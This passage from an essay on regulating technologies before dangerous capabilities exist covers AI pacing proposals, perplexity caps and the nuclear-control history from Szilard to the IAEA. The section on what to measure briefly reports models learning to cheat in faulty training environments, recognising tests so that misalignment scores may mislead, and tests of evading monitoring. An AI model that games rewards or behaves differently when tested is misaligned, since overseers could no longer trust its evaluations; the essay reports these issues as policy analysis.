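This result assumes that warnings are never false, that late measures cost the same and work as well as early ones, and that only the average cost matters. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following expected costs.

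| Change to the illustration | Act now | Wait, with q at 0.5 | Monitor, and act on a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 71 | 55.6 |
| Monitoring raises q only to 0.7 | 60 | 71 | 61.4 |
| Measures taken late avert 50% of the harm | 60 | 76 | 63.6 |
| The harm has a probability of 0.2 | 100 | 142 | 109.2 |
| The measures cost 10 | 50 | 70.5 | 54.8 |
| The measures cost 50 | 90 | 72.5 | 58 |
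| False warnings in 30% of harmless cases | 60 | 76.4 | 61 |

Acting immediately is better than monitoring when the harm is likely, the measures impose little burden, the monitoring is poor or the warnings are often false. It is also better when late measures work less well, which is Collingridge's power problem in numerical form. That case seems the most relevant to AI, since a rule about a model does much less once a million people have downloaded it. Burdensome measures favour waiting, and an early rule that misfires, as the 1992 law on digital tape recorders did, imposes a large burden relative to the harm it prevents.

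Monitoring still leaves a 2% chance that the harm arrives without warning and causes the full loss of 1,000. Acting now removes that chance, although it leaves a 10% chance of losing 400. A government that could survive a loss of 400 but not one of 1,000 might reasonably act now despite the higher average cost.

### *Radical Optionality* and the price of being ready

Winter and Bullock's proposal of April 2026 is close to the monitoring option. They assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution is a real possibility within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military uses will force governments to oversee it, and that the capacity for oversight takes years to build. They conclude that governments should prepare to regulate but not impose strict rules yet.

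They reject leaving everything to the market, since hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They also reject early prescriptive rules, such as banning AI research or licensing only developers who prove their systems safe, because they think governments have predicted technology badly and regulations are hard to remove. They apply similar reasoning to deregulation, arguing that Congress should not block the states' AI laws before deciding what should replace them.

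The proposal in *Radical Optionality* is a form of anticipatory governance as Guston defines it, though with a much larger budget. The paper presents the proposal as an alternative to anticipatory governance and claims that supporters of that approach trust regulators to predict the course of technology. That may be true of some supporters, but Guston's aim was to prepare without relying on a prediction.

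The measures include reports from AI companies to the government, protection for employees who report dangers, model testing, better security, and more specialists in government. In the illustration, testing and reports raise the chance of a timely warning, while specialists and legal powers help late measures work as well as early ones. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost unlimited sums on this, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. This goes too far, because the same argument would support nearly any AI programme and gives officials no way to choose between them. In the illustration, monitoring stops being worth buying at a price of 6.4, because acting at once is then cheaper.

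Winter and Bullock's boldest claim is that the measures would have a negligible effect on innovation. This is plausible for basic reporting, since a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send roughly one email every few months. It is less plausible for the other measures. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are somewhat more burdensome, that publishing trade secrets has a downside, and that loosely written whistleblower protections could help employees leave with valuable information. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) also finds "few free lunches" among the choices open to lawmakers.

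By late 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not fully kept the promise, because protecting their intellectual property makes such access expensive and annoying. If companies that volunteered for close inspection find it burdensome, a government should expect unwilling ones to find it more so.

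The proposal does not depend on that claim, however, because preparation in the illustration could cost three times as much as assumed and still be better than immediate action. A more serious worry is that officials who have built the capacity to regulate will be tempted to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise these officials, but this helps only if the politicians are less tempted than the officials are.

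### Conditional commitments

One way to prepare is to make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or warning sign appears. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon until safeguards stop it from doing so. People can support such a promise without agreeing on when the capability will arrive. Someone who thinks it is decades away can accept the promise because they expect it to require nothing until then, and someone who expects it next year gets a response that is ready in time.

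Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, drawing on ideas from a testing group now called METR. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own, and sixteen companies promised to write such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, helped spread the term "if-then commitments" that year.

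According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer using one of these frameworks specifies in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, then tests for them and bases decisions about development or release on the results. In one kind of test, beginners attempt simulated versions of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of the marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to what people could already do.

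Such a promise lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central pledge to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping would not help if less careful companies carried on.

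Some revision is healthy, because the first frameworks set limits for abilities that nobody had yet measured. But a company learns most about what a promise will require it to give up just as the promise is about to bind it, and it then has to judge a question in which it has a stake. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy a California law and kept another as its real policy. A legislature could make the condition binding, but it would also have to decide how much evidence is enough to trigger it, which is a smaller version of the evidence dilemma.

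### The proposals to pace development

By the autumn of 2026 some companies were discussing conditions on the speed of AI development. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The idea was popular but vague, and it barely existed as a policy. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing meant and, consistent with the premise about slow institutions, warned that policymakers would reach for flawed mechanisms later if nobody designed workable ones now.

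On November 30, Amodei (2026) gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing of the most capable models. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the plan would let the government block models it judged unsafe and require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

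The limit on self-improvement is a capability-based rule proposed before the capability it would govern exists. For 60 to 90 days after training a powerful model, a company could not use it to develop more capable successors. Amodei argues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, that AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may soon be able to, and that a delay would keep each new model from starting on the next one immediately.

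Acting on its own, Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the postponement, and that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

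Critics who want AI development to stop were unimpressed. The mathematician Häggström had earlier compared pacing to slowing down in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. On that assumption, a 14-day wait for each generation adds up to only 84 days.

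Verification is a separate problem. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's post on the blog Tech Trenches, observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. The 14-day rule also exempts safety work, and the company decides which work counts. The post accepts that some delay was real, because Anthropic had mentioned it in a legal filing to investors. Evaluators inside the company could check the rest, but companies have so far been slow to give them the access they would need.

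Amodei's plan also lets democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, and this condition may be the hardest to meet. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations had shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the previous year, yet people went on describing China as catching up. Without a specific figure for the lead, this condition can justify waiting forever, and a commitment that depends on it may never take effect.

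OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI argues that common standards matter because a company that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage. It had paused training of its own most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

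### What to measure

OpenAI chose perplexity as the measure for its threshold. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as programming and receives a reward for success. Perplexity measures only performance in pretraining. If p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, the model's loss is the average of −ln p over many pieces, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

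*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of what developers do to a model harnesses intelligence that pretraining has already created, so perplexity tracks the source of progress. OpenAI published its own figures on November 22, although they gave competitors a clearer view of its position.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the figures, released Anthropic's own and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses what reinforcement learning adds, it is easy to manipulate, and limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

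The evidence for the first drawback is strong. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so anyone tracking only perplexity over that period would have missed most of the progress.

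A company could get around a limit on loss by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model stayed just as capable. Even honest companies' losses are hard to compare, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A common limit would need a common test, on text that no company had used for training.

The third drawback matters most for safety. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay, the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model may learn to cheat if a faulty environment rewards cheating. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists scores for misaligned behaviour that fell from 3.19 for one of Anthropic's smaller models to 2.67 for its larger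 Fable 5.2. A limit that favoured small models with heavy reinforcement learning might therefore make misalignment worse. But Kaplan cautions that newer models are also better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may not be real.

The companies' positions are closer than the argument suggests. Kaplan's sharpest example counts against a cap on loss alone, but OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan wants to add a score for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, all checked by outside auditors. That combination seems better than any one number, but it gives companies more to dispute when a result is inconvenient.

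An imperfect cap could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download and estimated that, with perplexity held constant, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply exactly to them, particularly because a cap would give companies a reason to concentrate on the methods it didn't restrict.

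Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 computing operations. The 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at that level, so it would not have required reports on those models even if it had still been in force.

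## Nuclear fission: warnings before the bomb and controls after it

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was asking colleagues to keep part of nuclear physics secret years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could split. He had realised in 1933 that if a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, could strike a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those two could strike two more nuclei, and so on. Such a chain reaction might power industry or be used in a bomb.

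Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard was then considering. Szilard expected that many people would think action premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

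### The attempt at secrecy

News of fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. Nobody knew whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought it unlikely and answered Szilard's request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

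On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was the only other one doing a similar experiment. He warned that fission might make extremely dangerous bombs possible and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on restrictions. This came close to proposing a conditional commitment. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had given up the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

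The Columbia group had found the same thing, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington group working on fission promised their support.

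Joliot refused to withhold his team's results. He believed in open science, expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and might have had trouble raising money for power research if others published first. His team also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and an inaccurate American news report made them think the main result was already public. Much of this was reasonable given what physicists knew in April 1939. They imagined a bomb made of tons of natural uranium, which would not have worked.

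The French then published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

Secrecy worked better a year later, in 1940. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Columbia's George Pegram, who had earlier thought secrecy hopeless, asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. German physicists made their own, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing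 them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

Breit's success is good evidence that researchers can restrain themselves before a capability exists. But German troops were overrunning France at the time, and the field was small enough for one committee to read every paper. The physicists also continued their research and agreed only to keep the results from Germany, which is much easier to accept than giving up the work.

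### A wrong number and a sound conclusion

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of an element whose atoms differ in weight. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, estimated that the critical mass of pure uranium-235, the amount needed to sustain an explosive chain reaction, was about 600 grams. According to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the modern figure is about 46 kilograms, or 77 times as much.

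Most of the error came from the fission cross-section, which expresses how likely a neutron is to split a nucleus as the size of a target. Frisch and Peierls used a value that was much too large. Neutrons in their calculation therefore travelled too short a distance before splitting a nucleus, and a small sphere of uranium seemed large enough for them to do so before escaping. The radius of the critical sphere grows roughly in proportion to that distance, and its mass grows with the cube of the radius, so a radius a little under a quarter of the true one made the mass 77 times too small. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) recounts that James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, noticed that an American measurement of the cross-section was much lower and realised that the estimated mass must be too small.

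The conclusion still held after the correction, because an aircraft could also carry a bomb containing 46 kilograms of uranium. Reed called the analysis "fundamentally sound" in an earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). Frisch and Peierls had also pointed out the weak step themselves. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they told the British government that the critical size was the only uncertainty, that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build, and that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle the matter. This forecast would meet Grunwald's standard, since a reader could see which steps rested on experiment. Frisch and Peierls also asked for little at first beyond some experiments and a start on separating the isotope.

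They argued against waiting because no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, so the only effective reply was the threat of another one. Making the uranium would take at least several months, so a government that began only when it knew Germany had the bomb would be too late. Britain set up a committee, and its 1941 report helped persuade the United States to build the bomb.

Frisch and Peierls were right that an atomic bomb was possible, and they were reasonably cautious about Germany, saying only that it might be working on one. Germany never came close to having a bomb, but their warning led to the construction of the weapon. People who argue for acting early seldom consider the risk that a government at war may respond to a warning by trying to get the dangerous capability first.

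### Appeals for control before first use

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned of the British and American atomic bomb project. In a memorandum of July 1944, quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he argued that without timely agreement on control, any temporary advantage from the bomb might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He wanted the wartime allies, including the Soviet Union, to discuss control before the question of using the bomb arose. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he proposed open access to scientific information, international control of major industrial and military enterprises, and a standing committee of experts to adjust the controls as the science changed.

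Roosevelt and Churchill had already rejected the suggestion to tell the world about the project with a view to international control. Their agreement of September 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Very few people took part in the decision. After Roosevelt's death, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, so Churchill sent them a photograph of the British one (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

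Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, made a different appeal on June 11, 1945, five weeks before the first test. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) opposed a surprise attack on Japan whether or not international control was likely. If control was possible, it argued, an attack without warning would destroy the trust that control needed, and the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. If control was impossible, even a demonstration might be unwise, because it would start an arms race. Other countries would be more reluctant to enter the race if they had to guess whether a bomb could work.

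A visible demonstration that a weapon works gives rivals one of the most valuable facts about it. Before the atomic bomb was demonstrated, the Soviet government had already learned a great deal about it from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a colleague of Peierls at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Stalin therefore knew about the bomb while secrecy kept the public and most of Congress from debating it.

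Franck and colleagues expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Secretary of War Henry Stimson and advisers including Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer found the Franck group's recommendations unpersuasive. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

### Why the Acheson–Lilienthal Report rejected inspection

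In January 1946 the US government asked five consultants, including Oppenheimer, how an international body could control atomic energy. They answered in March with *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report after Dean Acheson, who chaired the government committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan they had started with, in which countries would promise not to make atomic bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise.

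Their central reason was that peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps. Both mine uranium and may then enrich it, which means raising the share of uranium-235, or put it in a reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium, another bomb material. A country could do all of this to generate electricity and still end up close to being able to build a bomb. Inspectors at its plants would have to find out what the government intended to do next, which they could not measure with instruments.

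Inspection also had practical weaknesses. The consultants cited an estimate that one plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to understand the technology as well as the operators did, because they could not search effectively for a factory that worked on a principle they did not know. Few good scientists would want a career inspecting factories. Foreign officials would cause resentment by questioning staff and checking the whereabouts of scientists, and every visit would imply that the host government might be lying. A country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

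The consultants instead proposed changing who owned the plants. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium (a metal from which reactors can also make bomb material). It would run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Because its staff would develop the technology as well as police it, the work would attract able people and keep their knowledge current. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and, under licence, run small research reactors and some power reactors.

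This would make violations far easier to recognise. An inspection treaty would allow national uranium mines, so inspectors would have to follow the ore to find out whether anyone was misusing it, whereas under the Authority a national mine would be a violation whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. This is a clear example of a capability-based rule, and the consultants chose it because they thought no other kind could be enforced.

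The plan still required a line between safe and dangerous activities, which depended partly on denaturing, or mixing bomb material with other isotopes so that it could still fuel a reactor but would not readily explode. The consultants considered a power reactor with denatured fuel reasonably safe, because a country that seized the fuel might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it. People questioned this at once, and the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) records that leading scientists from the wartime project met within weeks to review it. The idea has lasted for uranium, since most power reactors run on fuel that is far too dilute for a bomb, but it failed for plutonium, because a bomb maker can use almost any mixture of isotopes that a reactor produces. The consultants had expected the line to move, and made redrawing it part of the Authority's job.

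They also doubted that people could reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States did so in a bomb test in 1952. This error affected the plan less, because that bomb needed a fission explosion to set it off, so a body that controlled uranium would have controlled fusion bombs too. A rule on a material that every design needs can work even when the people who write it know little about the designs.

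The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if a government seized those on its own soil, the others would be warned and it would not gain a decisive lead. The United States would have to give up its monopoly, which the consultants thought could not last in any case. It would hand over its knowledge in stages and could keep making bombs until a later stage, which the plan did not specify.

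### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet test

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. *The Baruch Plan* called for an international authority with "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous activities, and for punishment of violators that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow.

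The two sides wanted the same steps in a different order, and each side's order put the other at risk. The United States wanted controls first, which would have opened Soviet territory to foreign surveyors while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first, which would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific.

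On December 30, 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had no real prospect of adoption, according to the Department of Energy's *international control*. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and almost exactly when Franck and colleagues had predicted. Only weeks before the test, the CIA had estimated that the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953.

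Bohr's supporters can argue that the offer came too late. In 1944 neither side had a finished weapon, but by 1946 the United States had bombs to give up and the Soviet Union had an urgent programme to stop. This is a plausible example of Collingridge's power problem, though nobody can show that an earlier offer would have succeeded. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, and they might well have thought the same in 1944.

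### Safeguards on materials

The system governments eventually built looks much more like the inspection plan the consultants rejected. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, including plants of their own.

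Much of an inspector's work is accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Its timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect the diversion of that amount, with shorter times for material that is closer to being usable in a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
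|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Unused uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The 25 kilograms is less than the critical mass of 46 kilograms because the larger figure is for a bare sphere. A bomb designer can use less uranium by surrounding it with material that reflects escaping neutrons back into it, or by compressing it with explosives.

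These rules work best where the dangerous material is scarce. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its operators can measure the flow to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone could miss a theft of that size, though cameras, seals and frequent checks make one harder. The IAEA also estimates that a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, well within the one-month detection goal. For plants of this kind, the consultants' doubts about inspection still look justified.

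India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, showed the weakness of rules based on purpose. India had never joined the treaty. It used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. It had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The consultants had wanted to avoid such arguments by making the operation illegal, whatever its motive.

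Exporting countries responded with rules about capability. In 1978 a group of them, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published a list of items that members would export only under IAEA safeguards. They also agreed to be cautious about selling plants for enrichment or reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The suppliers then added dual-use equipment to their controls, and the IAEA sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

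In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy was arguing for a separate treaty to limit nuclear tests and meant the forecast as a warning of what might happen without one, so the lower number doesn't show that his forecast was unreasonable. The lower number also doesn't prove that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, because American security guarantees, diplomatic pressure and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from building bombs.

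People who prefer rules on present uses argue that a capability does not determine what its owner will do. The gap between forecast and outcome supports this claim. Japan and Germany could have built bombs decades ago but did not. But monitoring a capability doesn't require treating its owner as an enemy. IAEA inspectors account for Japan's large stock of plutonium while Japan continues to use nuclear power.

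The outcome is also much better than the consultants expected. They had called the chances of safety "hopeless" if countries carried out the dangerous activities themselves. One reason is that few countries have large enrichment or reprocessing plants, partly because suppliers restricted their export. Governments in effect adopted the consultants' distinction between safer and more dangerous activities, but not international ownership.

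Nuclear weapons therefore provide strong evidence for regulating capability, but weaker evidence for doing so before the capability exists. If countries had only promised never to use atomic bombs, one could have broken that promise without giving the others any warning. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium give some warning, and they place little burden on peaceful users, most of whom can manage without either material in weapon-usable form. But governments wrote all of these controls after Hiroshima, and early action before then had produced scientific secrecy and the bomb.

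### The comparison with AI

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, have suggested an international body for AI modelled on the IAEA. Their case starts with the scale of the possible harm. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reject much of the comparison but accept that both technologies carry catastrophic risks, serve peaceful and violent ends, and developed amid rivalry between great powers. They also see a useful precedent in the Cold War, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union a technology for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, since each side was safer if the other had it too.

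Supporters also compare the specialised chips used to train AI to uranium. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of these chips, and according to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for it. The supply chain is also narrow, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

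The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants said control was feasible because a bomb needed uranium, and would have been vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Critics think AI is harder to control than uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points to the large-scale smuggling of advanced chips into China and to better algorithms that get more from each chip. Other countries may eventually learn to make the chips themselves. People can also copy a finished model indefinitely, while every new bomb needs more plutonium or enriched uranium.

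AI has no equivalent of low-enriched fuel either. A reactor can run on uranium that is useless in a bomb, but Klyman and Piliero note that an AI system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They would rather limit what states do with AI, and cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. American officials later accused China of breaking that pledge, so compliance with rules about conduct is also hard to verify.

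AI Frontiers adds that even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The claim about AI is true of most commercial uses but less convincing for particular dangers. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws gave Anthropic a large advantage in one step.

Ownership is another difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments built the first atomic bombs, but Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two. They think this makes AI harder to contain. But private ownership could make domestic oversight easier, because a government can order a company on its own territory to admit inspectors, while no government could have ordered the Soviet Union to do so.

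*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), by a physicist and former US under secretary for science, makes the most systematic case against nuclear-style control. Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how AI is used within their own countries, in hiring or medicine for example, but denies that they can control the development of more capable systems worldwide. He gives three reasons: nobody can verify compliance, governments have strong incentives to cheat, and AI's benefits are too broad for voters to accept restraint for long.

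Koonin ranks technologies by how easily outsiders can detect a weapons programme. Nuclear weapons are at the easy end, because enrichment plants, reactors and tests leave physical traces. Biological weapons are in the middle, because companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Koonin puts AI at the hard end, because training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers looks, from outside, like running a weather forecast.

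This is persuasive for a model of that size, but developers of the most capable models use data centres that draw as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. A satellite cannot show what the chips are calculating, but inspectors inside the building could learn much more. Verification may therefore be possible for frontier models but not for those that become cheap to build a few years later, a gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan could not close.

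Koonin's second reason applies to nuclear weapons too. The paper argues that governments keep agreements when doing so requires little sacrifice and break them otherwise, and that AI brings military power as well as wealth. A treaty might then restrain open democracies while secretive states ignored it. This is a serious problem for any treaty without good verification, but most countries did give up nuclear weapons, in some cases because an ally promised to defend them. No comparable offer exists for a country that gives up advanced AI, and it is unclear what one would include.

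Koonin argues that restraining AI would anger oncologists, farmers and teachers who benefit from it, whereas the main purpose of nuclear weapons is mass destruction. This contrast relies partly on hindsight, because in 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants also expected great benefits from atomic energy. They quoted scientists who hoped for cancer treatments, and designed their Authority to develop these uses. Atomic energy proved less widely useful than they hoped. But AI already benefits a very large number of people, so Koonin is probably right about the political reaction.

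The paper recommends confidential reporting by American AI companies, stronger defences, continued American leadership, public money for research into how models work, and international agreements on a few narrow dangers, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Koonin thinks such harmful applications are distinct enough from beneficial ones to prohibit. Klyman and Piliero's example of drugs and nerve poisons suggests that they often are not, and inspectors enforcing such a ban would again have to judge what the user intended.

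The proposal for an IAEA for AI faces the same difficulty. The IAEA inspects plants that countries own. The consultants rejected that arrangement in 1946 because peaceful and military work shared the same steps, and peaceful and military uses of AI have even more steps in common. If their argument holds for AI, it supports an international body that develops the most capable models itself and forbids anyone else to do so. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to share control of uranium mines, and the United States and China would find it at least as hard to hand over their leading AI laboratories.

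## Gene splicing in 1975 and bird flu experiments in 2011

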